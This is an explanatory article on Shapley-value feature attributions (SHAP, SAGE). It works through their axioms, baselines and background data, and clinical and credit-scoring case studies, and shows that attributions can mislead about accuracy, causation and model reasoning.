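# Shapley-Value Explanations in Model Evaluation: How Reliable They Are and What They Show About a Model

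## How Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that turns a set of inputs, called features, into an output. For example, it may estimate the probability of default from the details of a loan application, or the price of an apartment from its description. An attribution is a number that gives one feature's share of the model's output. Shapley-value methods compute attributions with a formula from cooperative game theory. The best known is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

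*Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP* (Molnar, 2023) illustrates the result with an invented apartment. The model predicts a price of €300,000, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. The attributions might be €30,000 for a nearby park, €10,000 for the floor area, €0 for being on the second floor and minus €50,000 for a ban on cats. They add up to minus €10,000, the difference between this prediction and the average.

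Evaluators want such numbers because accuracy doesn't show what a model relies on. Developers measure accuracy by running the model on a test set of examples kept out of training and counting how often its output matches the recorded outcome, regardless of how the model produced it. If income and credit history are correlated in a bank's data, a model built on income can score as well as one built on credit history. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska et al., 2026) gives a similar illustration, in which a loan rejection is attributed mainly to income under one model and to credit history under another, although the two perform identically. Someone who can choose between the models can therefore also choose how the rejection is explained.

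Models that predict about equally well can give different accounts of the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek (2023) constructed an example in which four models of one synthetic dataset have practically the same predictive performance but give four different accounts of how the variables relate. The example shows that the effect can occur, but not how often it does. For real data, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites a comparison on a large collection of cancer samples, in which different types of classifiers reached similar accuracy with substantially different top-ranked genes. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, hold that many real prediction tasks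 rarely have a single best model. Two models can also assign an individual case to the same class based on different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity.

### The formula

Shapley values were developed for a problem in which several players earn something together and have to divide it, although they contributed unequally. Any subset of the players, from nobody to everybody, is a coalition. A value function $v$ gives each coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$, which is what its members could obtain without the others. In a prediction, the features are the players. A coalition is a set of features treated as known while the rest are treated as absent, and $v(S)$ is usually the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to coalition $S$ is the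 change in value when $i$ joins, $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$.

A feature has many marginal contributions, one for each coalition it could join. Measuring only the last of these, by removing the feature from the full set and seeing how far the output moves, can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two values is 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result certain, because the other is still 1. Removing one value at a time therefore gives both zero credit, although together they determine the result. With both values hidden, and 0 and 1 equally likely for each, the chance of a true result is 3/4. Whichever value is revealed first raises that chance by 1/4, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the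 two possible orders, each value gets 1/8.

The Shapley value applies this averaging to any number of players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it through a random line-up. Put the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and credit each player with what he adds to those ahead of him. His value is the average of that credit. Many orders put the same set of players ahead of player $i$, so one can group them and write the average as a sum over coalitions:

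$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$, $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that lacks $i$. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to that coalition, and the fraction in front is its weight. The weight is the share of all $n!$ orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. Those members can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining features in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways after it. For any feature, the weights add up to 1.

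Molnar's example of a shared taxi illustrates the weights with three players. Alice's ride alone would cost 15 dollars, Bob's 25 and Charlie's 38. Alice and Bob together would pay 25, Alice and Charlie 41, Bob and Charlie 51, and all three 51. Alice adds 15 dollars to the fare if she joins an empty taxi, nothing if she joins Bob, 3 if she joins Charlie and nothing if she joins both. Across the six possible orders of joining, she comes first twice, second after Bob once, second after Charlie once, and last twice. Her share is (2 × 15 + 0 + 3 + 2 × 0)/6, or 5.50 dollars. The same calculation gives Bob 15.50 and Charlie 30, and the three shares add up to the full fare of 51.

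The arithmetic is simple, but $n$ features form $2^n$ coalitions, which is more than a million for twenty features. In practice, software therefore either estimates the values from a sample of coalitions, as KernelSHAP does, or uses the structure of a particular kind of model, as TreeSHAP does for decision trees.

### The axioms, and what is unique

Averaging over orders is only one way of dividing a prediction that seems reasonable. The argument for choosing it is based on four axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet.

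The efficiency axiom requires the shares to add up to the whole, so the attributions for a prediction sum to that prediction minus the average prediction. The literature on explanations calls this property completeness. The symmetry axiom requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them, so the order of the features in the data cannot matter. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. A feature that the model ignores therefore gets zero attribution if its presence leaves every coalition's value unchanged. This condition holds in marginal SHAP, which fills in absent features without regard to the known ones.

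Additivity requires that if one adds the value functions of two games with the same players, each player's share in the combined game equals the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. Molnar illustrates this with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To get a feature's attribution for the forest, one can compute its attribution for each tree and average the results.

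Shapley proved in 1953 that the formula above is the only rule of division that satisfies all four axioms. (Some statements of the theorem, including the one in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, have three axioms because they fold the null-player condition into efficiency.) Breaking the value function into parts, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do, shows why the axioms allow only one rule. For every group of features $W$, let $I(W)$ be what the group yields jointly, beyond what its smaller subgroups already yield. The value of a coalition is then the sum of $I(W)$ over all the groups inside it.

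Now consider a game that consists of one such piece and nothing else. Features outside $W$ add nothing, so the null-player axiom gives them zero. Features inside $W$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and by efficiency those shares total $I(W)$. Each member of the group must therefore receive $I(W)$ divided by the number of members. Additivity puts the pieces back together:

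$$\phi_i=\sum_{W\ni i}\frac{I(W)}{|W|}$$

The sum runs over all groups that contain $i$, and it equals the average over orders. The axioms therefore imply that each joint effect is split equally among the inputs in its group. This equal split is a convention for sharing and need not correspond to anything in the model.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reach the same formula from a different set of conditions. Local accuracy is their version of efficiency. Missingness gives no credit to a feature absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other inputs, its attribution does not fall. They conclude that any method of the same additive form that departs from Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The theorem assumes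 a given way of representing absent features, which users easily overlook. In the language of games, the Shapley values are unique once someone has chosen a value function, but neither the axioms nor the model determines that choice.

### A worked example

Take a model with two yes/no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$f(a,b)=10+4a+2b+6ab$$

The last term is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both features are present. The case to explain has $a=b=1$. The baseline, which supplies the value of any absent feature, has $a=b=0$. Four coalitions are possible.

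| Features treated as known | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | a = 0, b = 0 | 10 |
| a | a = 1, b = 0 | 14 |
| b | a = 0, b = 1 | 12 |
| a and b | a = 1, b = 1 | 22 |

The inputs $a$ and $b$ can join in two orders. If $a$ joins first, it raises the output from 10 to 14, adding 4, and $b$ then adds 8. If $b$ joins first, it raises the output from 10 to 12, adding 2, and $a$ then adds 10. The Shapley value of $a$ is the average of 4 and 10, which is 7. The Shapley value of $b$ is the average of 8 and 2, which is 5. The two values sum to 12, the difference between the prediction of 22 and the baseline output of 10.

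The formula of the model shows where these numbers come from. Feature $a$ has an effect of 4 by itself and feature $b$ an effect of 2, and the 6 belongs to the pair. Half of the 6 goes to each, so 7 is 4 plus 3 and 5 is 2 plus 3. A person who sees only the attributions, 7 and 5, has no way to undo the sum. The interaction has vanished from the report, and quite different models produce the same one:

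| Model | Attributions for a = b = 1 | Output for a = 1, b = 0 | Output for a = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab | 7 and 5 | 14 | 12 |
| 10 + 7a + 5b | 7 and 5 | 17 | 15 |
| 10 + a − b + 12ab | 7 and 5 | 11 | 9 |

The model in the second row has no interaction. In the third, feature $b$ alone lowers the output from 10 to 9, but its attribution for this prediction is still plus 5. All the attributions are correct under the definition. They divide the 12 points among the features, but finding the output for some other input requires further evaluations of the model.

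An example in Lundberg and Lee's paper shows that a feature's Shapley value can differ from the effect of removing that feature. A hypothetical sickness score is 2 when a patient has both fever and cough, 5 when the patient has only one of them, and 0 otherwise. Against a baseline of no symptoms, a patient with both gets 1 point for fever and 1 for cough, because each symptom raises the score by 5 if it is added first and lowers it by 3 if it is added second, which averages to 1. Removing the fever would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5, though a reader who sees a value of +1 for fever may well expect the score to fall. Extensions of the method, such as the Shapley interaction index, report joint effects separately, but an ordinary list of SHAP values has only one number per feature.

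The uniqueness theorem leaves the choice of baseline to the analyst, and the first model shows that two baselines can give different divisions that both satisfy all four axioms. If the case stays the same but the baseline changes to $a=1$, $b=0$, feature $a$ has the same value in the case as in the baseline. It therefore adds nothing to any coalition and gets 0, although it ranked first under the old baseline. Feature $b$ gets the whole difference, 22 minus 14, which is 8.

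SHAP normally replaces the single baseline with an average over background data, a set of examples that supply values for the absent features. Suppose that in the background each of the two features is 1 half of the time, independently of the other. The average prediction is then 14.5. With only $a$ known to be 1, the expected output is 18, the mean of 14 and 22. With only $b$ known to be 1, it is 17. Averaging over the two orders as before gives 4.25 for $a$ and 3.25 for $b$, which add up to 22 minus 14.5. Feature $a$ has had attributions of 7, 0 and 4.25 for the same prediction of the same model, so an attribution means little unless the reader knows which baseline or background data it was computed against.

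### Linear models

For a linear model one can work out the values by hand, and the result makes a useful check on one's intuition. Let the prediction be an intercept plus a weighted sum of the features, $f(x)=c+\sum_j w_j x_j$. In marginal SHAP, the expected output for a coalition $S$ uses the actual values of the features in $S$ and the background means of all the others:

$$E[\text{output}\mid S]=c+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_jE[x_j]$$

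When feature $i$ joins, one term changes from $w_iE[x_i]$ to $w_ix_i$ and the rest stay as they were. The marginal contribution is the same whichever features joined earlier, and since the weights in the Shapley formula add up to 1, the average is that same amount:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-E[x_i])$$

In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Suppose a credit model adds 2 points for every thousand euros of income, and the mean income in the background data is 50,000 euros. An applicant who earns 40,000 gets an attribution of −20 points for income. One who earns 50,000 gets zero, even though the model applies the same coefficient to both incomes. A SHAP value of zero therefore does not show that a model ignores a feature.

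Lundberg and Lee give this result as a corollary, using the intercept $c$ as the starting value to which the attributions are added. This is correct if every feature has a mean of zero. Otherwise, the starting value must be the mean prediction, $c+\sum_j w_jE[x_j]$, so that it and the attributions sum to the output.

### From game theory to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, and it became "a central solution concept in cooperative game theory" (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*), with applications in economics and politics. Statisticians later used it to divide importance among the variables of a linear regression, which required refitting the regression for every subset of variables. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to single predictions of any classifier without retraining, and used sampling to reduce the computation. They handled absent features by averaging predictions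 uniformly over all possible values of those features. Lundberg and Lee described their preliminary paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), as an extension of that work. In 2017 they named the approach SHAP, defined the value of a coalition as the expected prediction given the known features, and showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form. Molnar attributes much of SHAP's later popularity to the open-source software that came with it.

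### From single predictions to a ranking

The attributions described so far are local, meaning that each set explains a single prediction. The same feature can have a large positive value for one apartment or applicant and a negative value for the next. To describe the model as a whole, evaluators usually compute each feature's global importance, which is the mean of its absolute SHAP values over all cases in a dataset. Molnar describes the sum of absolute values instead, which gives the same ranking because it equals the mean multiplied by the number of cases.

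Dropping the signs is necessary because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. In a linear model with marginal SHAP, every feature would score zero if the explained cases were also the background, because deviations from a mean average out to zero. With absolute values, a feature's global importance in such a model is the size of its coefficient times the average distance of its values from their mean. A feature can therefore rank high because its coefficient is large or because it varies a lot in that dataset. The ranking for the same model may differ in a population whose incomes vary less.

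The mean also hides whether a feature has a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few. Among a hundred applicants, one feature might move each prediction by 1 point, up or down, so its global importance is 1. Another might move the predictions of five applicants by 15 points and leave the other ninety-five unchanged, so its global importance is 0.75. The second feature ranks lower, although it may decide the outcome for those five people. The local values would show its large effect on them.

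The calculation does not use recorded outcomes. It divides the differences between the model's outputs for various inputs among the features, whether those outputs are right or wrong, so a feature that causes the model's worst errors can top the global ranking. A related method does use outcomes, because it divides the model's prediction error instead of its output. When an evaluation includes a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values beside an accuracy figure, the length of each bar shows how far a feature moves the predictions. Neither the bars nor the accuracy figure shows how much of the accuracy is due to a particular feature.

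## How Shapley explanations are used beside performance tests, and what is claimed for them

Clinical researchers produce SHAP charts in a fairly standard way. They train several models on part of their data, compare them on held-out cases, and choose one by its test score. They then compute SHAP values for the chosen model, usually on the held-out cases, plot them, and report the top-ranked features. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, call SHAP the dominant explanation method in their field.

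Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the whole sequence in *Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification*. They wanted to prioritise people in a Chinese screening programme for colonoscopy using only a questionnaire and a simple physical examination. Their data covered 4,108 people aged 50 to 74, of whom 816 had polyps. They set aside 20% for validation, cut 36 candidate features to 21, and trained nine kinds of model on the remaining 80%, adding synthetic cases to equalise the numbers with and without polyps.

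XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, had the highest AUC, 0.672. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen person with the condition higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance level. Ye and colleagues still preferred LightGBM, a similar program, because it found 106 of the 163 people with polyps in the validation set, a recall of 65%. They had set the cut-off score using the same validation set, so recall on new people would probably be lower.

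They then explained LightGBM with four kinds of SHAP plot. In a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values, current smoking ranked first, followed by sex and a family history of polyps. A beeswarm plot has one dot per person for each feature, placed by SHAP value, so it shows the signs and spread that the bar chart leaves out. Dependence plots show one feature's SHAP values against its actual values. Force plots show one person's attributions as arrows that push the prediction up or down from the average.

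### Four kinds of claim

Ye and colleagues draw very different kinds of conclusions from these plots. It helps to sort them by type of claim, because each type needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example from the polyp study | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| About the output: a feature moved this prediction, relative to a stated background | Age and family history pushed one person's score up | Attributions with a stated background and scale, checked by running the model on changed inputs |
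| About accuracy: a feature helps the model predict correctly | Smoking, sex and family history drive the model's predictive power | Recorded outcomes, and the change in error when the model lacks the feature |
| About the world: a feature causes the outcome | The effect of BMI goes from "protective to causative" above 25 | An experiment, or observational data with defensible causal assumptions |
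| About reasoning: the attributions describe how the model reached its output | The plots show how LightGBM "integrates disparate clinical signals" | Access to the model's intermediate steps, and tests that alter them |

SHAP is designed to support claims about a model's output, but even these claims can be misreported. In one force plot, a "high-risk" 69-year-old has a predicted score of 0.178, below the average prediction of 0.198. By completeness, this person's attributions must add up to −0.020, so the features that lowered the score outweighed age and family history. The "low-risk" person in the other plot scored 0.143. Ye and colleagues recommend priority colonoscopy for scores above 0.1395, so both people would qualify if the plots and the cut-off use the same scale.

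The choice of background also matters here. The average prediction is close to 19.9%, the share of study participants who had polyps. But of the 18,914 people in the programme who completed a colonoscopy, 12,094 (64%) had polyps, and the study's exclusion rules removed most of them.

Ye and colleagues base their claim about accuracy on the bar chart, which does not use recorded outcomes. A different value function can supply the missing evidence, as explained in the discussion of loss below.

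The claims about the world have the weakest support. The researchers measured everything once, during screening, and they concede that this rules out definitive causal conclusions. Their discussion still matches the plots to medical knowledge, and some of the matches do not hold. They report that risk is lower below a threshold at age 50, but the study had no participants under 50. They also report that the SHAP values for waist circumference fall sharply above about 85 cm, so the model lowers its estimate for larger waists. Yet they cite this threshold as agreeing with research that links larger waists to higher risk.

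Marginal SHAP values cannot support a claim about how a model reasons, because they depend only on the model's outputs for various inputs. Suppose one program adds up risk points, and another always gives the same outputs by looking up each answer in a stored table. Their marginal SHAP values are identical even though they work differently, so one has to look inside the programs to tell them apart.

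### Association and cause

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning-based online prediction model for recurrence risk*, are more careful about causal claims. They used records of 829 patients from three hospitals to predict whether a liver abscess caused by the bacterium *Klebsiella pneumoniae* would come back after treatment. They trained seven kinds of model on 506 patients from two of the hospitals, then tested them on 216 other patients from those two hospitals, and then on 107 from the third.

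Zhang and colleagues chose XGBoost, although three of the other models had a higher AUC on the internal test. Two of those three did much worse at the third hospital. The other, a random forest, reached 0.900 there, against 0.904 for XGBoost. This difference means very little, because only 21 of the 107 patients there had recurrences and the uncertainty intervals of both models run from about 0.81 or 0.82 to 0.99. The team computed SHAP values only for XGBoost, so readers cannot tell whether the random forest would have produced the same list of important features.

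The list starts with procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, followed by an organ failure score and type 2 diabetes. Zhang and colleagues state that these results reflect statistical associations, not definitive causal relationships. They also offer a biological mechanism for nearly every feature, such as the way long-term high blood sugar weakens immune cells. The evidence for these mechanisms comes from other research, and the SHAP analysis shows only that this model's predictions vary with diabetes. They describe one explanation, for the odd rise and fall of the SHAP values for the clotting protein fibrinogen, as an inference that still needs testing.

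Even apart from questions of cause, a bend in a dependence plot shows only where the model's output changes. In this study, the SHAP values for procalcitonin rise quickly once its level passes 2.0 ng/mL, and Zhang and colleagues give a patient above 2.0 as an example of someone at high risk who should have intensive follow-up. But in their patient table, the median procalcitonin of patients who had *no* recurrence was 2.55 in the training set, 3.8 in the internal test set and 4.3 at the third hospital, so a cut-off of 2.0 would label more than half of them high-risk. Setting a threshold for follow-up requires counting how many patients it flags rightly and wrongly.

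Interpreting a SHAP value also depends on the scale of the model's output. Two single-patient plots in the study end at −4.71 and 0.809. Because one is negative, the scale cannot be probability. SHAP values for XGBoost classifiers are normally in log-odds, which would make the predicted probabilities about 1% and 69%. On that scale, an attribution of 0.5 changes the probability much more for the second patient than for the first.

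The same difficulty arises in the anaesthesiology review by Wang and colleagues. They describe studies of the fall in blood pressure after a patient receives anaesthetic drugs, in which SHAP ranked the dose of propofol, a common anaesthetic, among the main predictors. They write that such analyses turn a bare probability into modifiable targets, but warn that SHAP values are correlational and that raising a patient's blood pressure beforehand would not necessarily reduce the risk in proportion. Both statements are reasonable if "target" means a hypothesis to test in a trial.

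The review's example of dexamethasone is less convincing. In a model of nausea after surgery, this drug had strongly negative SHAP values. Doctors know that it prevents nausea, so the review takes the match as reassurance that the model "has learned the relevant biology". But a model can learn the association from patient records without any representation of biology. The match is reassuring because earlier research had already shown that the drug prevents nausea, and a SHAP plot cannot replace such research where nobody has done it.

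In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) state more firmly that features with high SHAP values may reflect associations, confounding or flaws in the data, and that causal questions need separate methods. They also want researchers to test whether the explanations are stable when the analysis is repeated, and whether the top features are medically plausible. An implausible top feature is a good reason to distrust the model, but a plausible one is weak evidence in its favour, because researchers can find a medical explanation for almost any curve. The polyp study's interpretation of waist circumference is an example.

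### Attributing the loss instead of the output

To find out whether a feature helps a model predict correctly, one can keep Shapley's formula and change the value function. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, did this with a method they call SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE). It starts from a loss, which is a number for how wrong a prediction is, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The value of a coalition $S$ is the amount by which knowing its features reduces the average loss, compared with always predicting the mean:

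$$v(S)=E\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-E\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $Y$ is the recorded outcome, $f_\varnothing$ is the mean prediction, and $f_S(X_S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley values of this game add up to the model's total reduction in loss. A feature lowers the loss on average if its value is positive and raises it if its value is negative.

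A small example shows how much this can differ from ordinary SHAP. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal features. The true outcome is $y=x_1$, but the model predicts $f=x_1+x_2$, so it adds pure noise to a perfect prediction. Because the model is linear and both features have mean zero, each feature's SHAP value is the feature's own value. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, for both features, and a bar chart would show two bars of equal length.

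The loss tells the features apart:

| Features known | Expected output | Mean squared error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 2 | −1 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ | 1 | 0 |

If $x_1$ joins first, it reduces the error by 1. If it joins after $x_2$, it raises the error reduction from −1 to 0, also a gain of 1, so its Shapley share is +1. Feature $x_2$ lowers the reduction from 0 to −1 if it joins first and from 1 to 0 if it joins second, so its share is −1. The shares add up to zero because this model does no better than always guessing the mean.

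An evaluator would notice a model that bad from its test score, but the problem also occurs in models that score well. The model $f=x_1+0.5x_2$ removes 75% of the squared error, which many researchers would be pleased with. The bar for $x_2$ is 0.40, half as long as the bar for $x_1$, but $x_2$'s share of the reduction in error is −0.25. Deleting $x_2$, the second-ranked feature, from the formula would make the predictions perfect.

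Training is meant to reduce error, so with plenty of data it would push the weight of $x_2$ towards zero. Covert and colleagues prove that no feature of an optimal model has a negative SAGE value when the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. A negative value that isn't due to estimation noise therefore means that the model is not optimal for the data at hand, perhaps because it has fitted chance patterns in a small training set or because the data have changed.

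One limit of SAGE is that its formal definition gives equal credit to two features that are exact copies, even if the model uses only one of them. Covert and colleagues accept that an unused feature may receive credit and think this is sometimes desirable. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) treats this as violating a minimal requirement for importance scores. In practice, the SAGE software samples values for absent features independently of the known ones, so the scores more closely reflect what the model uses.

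Simpler methods may also do nearly as well. Covert and colleagues trained several thousand models on different subsets of features and checked whether the summed importance of the features in a subset predicted how well its model performed. The correlation for SAGE was 0.99 on data from a bank's marketing campaign but only 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. They also tried a permutation test, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures the rise in error. Its correlation was within 0.004 of SAGE's on all five datasets. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP.

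Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested whether feature-ranking methods could identify the six relevant features in synthetic data. They drew 100 random resamples of the data and checked the six features that each method ranked highest. When the data had 200 cases of the rarer outcome per feature, SAGE usually picked the right six and mean absolute SHAP rarely did. With 100 such cases per feature, every method almost always failed to pick the right six. The AUC was 1.0 throughout, so it could not be used to tell which list was right.

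Wallsberger and colleagues also tried Shapley effects, a global method that attributes the model's output and needs no recorded outcomes. It did about as well as SAGE, so the experiment does not support crediting SAGE's success to its use of the loss. Selecting features is also a different task from explaining a model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against treating any global Shapley score as a selection rule, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen.

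### Errors, leaked features and proxies

Evaluators also use attributions to find out what has gone wrong with a model. Covert and colleagues tried this on the bank's marketing data by damaging one feature at a time in the test set. In one version they moved every month forward by one, and in two others they converted the length of the phone call from minutes to seconds or to hours. Accuracy fell each time, and comparing the SAGE values with those from the undamaged data pointed to the altered feature. This check is useful for a model already in service, though the experiment covered only three faults, each in a single feature.

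Explaining one wrong prediction is harder. In the model $f=x_1+x_2$ used earlier, a case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$ has an outcome of 1 and a prediction of 3. The squared error is 4, whereas the mean prediction of 0 would have had a squared error of 1. The SHAP values, 1 and 2, show how much each feature moved the prediction but not which one caused the error. Attributing the loss gives −1 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. Feature $x_1$ is assigned a third of the increase in error even though it equals the outcome exactly, because adding it after $x_2$ raises a prediction that is already too high. The attribution to $x_1$ stops being negative only when it is averaged over many cases.

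A leaked feature contains information that the model will not have in actual use. One example is the length of the marketing call, which a bank cannot know when it is choosing whom to call. Ordinary SHAP may rank such a feature high, and so may SAGE, because the leak is also present in the test data and improves accuracy there. A surprisingly high rank is a reason to investigate whether the feature is leaked, which requires finding out when and how it was recorded.

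Some data leaks don't make any one feature stand out. For example, if researchers fill in missing values before they split the data, information from the test cases gets into training and raises the test score. Zhang, Xu and Smith recommend splitting the data first and filling in each part separately.

Proxies, which are features that stand in for something else, raise a similar problem. In the polyp study, education ranked just behind the top three features. Education could stand in for diet, income or access to doctors, and the SHAP plot cannot show which. In lending, the worry is usually that a model that isn't given ethnicity uses the applicant's address in its place. Ethnicity then has no SHAP value, but this doesn't show that the model treats ethnic groups equally. To check that, one has to compare the decisions across groups and test how well the remaining features predict group membership.

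### Transparency rules and credit refusals

Researchers often add that regulators require explanations. Wang and colleagues write that the EU AI Act makes transparency and explainability foundational requirements for medical decision support. The Act's wording is looser. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use the system, such as a hospital or a bank. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and known risks, but must describe its technical capacity to explain its output only "where applicable".

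Article 13 does not mention SHAP or any other method. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* reasonably lists explainability techniques among the practices that can help a provider comply. A SHAP chart may be useful in the instructions, but including one does not show that the provider complies.

These duties also start later than many papers suggest. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). For the systems listed in Annex III, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI under the product laws in Annex I, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to RGPD's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*.

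People significantly affected by a credit refusal have a separate right, under RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, but it covers only high-risk systems. The amendment also postpones the rules that classify those systems, so it is unclear whether an applicant could rely on the right before December 2027. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

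A lender could use SHAP to give reasons for a refusal by naming the features with the most negative attributions. Suppose a credit score adds 2 points for every thousand euros of income and subtracts 10 for every late payment, and the lender requires 80 points. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and two late payments scores 60. If the background is all applicants, who average €46,000 and 1.5 late payments, marginal SHAP gives −12 for income and −5 for late payments, so income is the main reason for the refusal. If the background is only accepted applicants, who might average €48,000 and 0.2 late payments, the attributions are −16 and −18, and late payments become the main reason.

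Both answers are correct about the output, and the lender can choose between them by choosing the background. The applicant can't learn from either one what would have changed the decision. In this model, either an extra €10,000 of income or a record without late payments would have changed it. If the late payments are a mistake in the lender's files, the applicant also needs to know which data the lender used, wherever those data rank in the chart.

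## What it means for an input to be absent

The lender in the last example could change the main reason for a refusal by choosing different background data. Even after choosing that data, it must decide how to fill in absent features. A credit model needs a value for every feature, so it cannot run on an applicant's income alone. To find the value of the coalition that contains only income, the software must supply a number of late payments. It could use a fixed reference value, the number from a randomly chosen applicant, or the number from an applicant with a similar income. Each rule gives a different value function, so the Shapley values for the same prediction can differ.

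### Four value functions

In the formulas below, $x$ is the case to explain, $x'$ is a reference case, and $X$ is a random case from the background. The subscript $S$ marks the known features, and $\bar S$ marks the absent ones.

| Version | Value of coalition $S$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | $f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$ | What is the output if the absent features have the values of one chosen reference case? |
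| Marginal | $E[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})]$ | What is the average output if someone sets the inputs in $S$ and the others vary as they do in the background? |
| Conditional | $E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | What output should one expect after learning only the features in $S$? |
| Causal | $E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$ | What output should one expect if someone changed the features in $S$ in the world, and the change affected other features? |

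The first attributions for the model with features $a$ and $b$ were 7 and 5, and they used a fixed baseline. The marginal version averages such attributions over the background, while the conditional version draws the absent features from cases similar to the one being explained. The symbol $do$, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets a feature to a value instead of observing that it has that value.

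Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, then assumed that features are independent so that they could compute the marginal expectation instead. Both versions have been called SHAP ever since. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses "plain SHAP" for the conditional version and notes that other authors use the same phrase for the marginal one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal value function the most common, and recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). Many authors also call the marginal version "interventional", so it can be mistaken for the causal version. In marginal SHAP, the intervention changes the numbers fed to the program, and changing one input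 has no effect on the others.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The marginal and conditional versions agree when features are independent but can differ when they are dependent, as a small example shows. Let $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so the model returns its first input and ignores the second. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. In the case to explain, both features equal 1.

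| Features known | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Marginal SHAP sets $x_2$ to 1 and draws $x_1$ from the whole population, where its mean is 0. Conditional SHAP draws $x_1$ only from cases where $x_2$ is 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the mean of $x_1$ in those cases is 0.8.

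In the marginal version, $x_1$ adds 1 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, which averages to 0.6. Feature $x_2$ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.4. So conditional SHAP gives 40% of the credit to a feature that does not appear in the model's formula.

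This does not violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Here $x_2$ adds 0.8 to the value of the empty coalition, even though changing it never changes the output of $f$.

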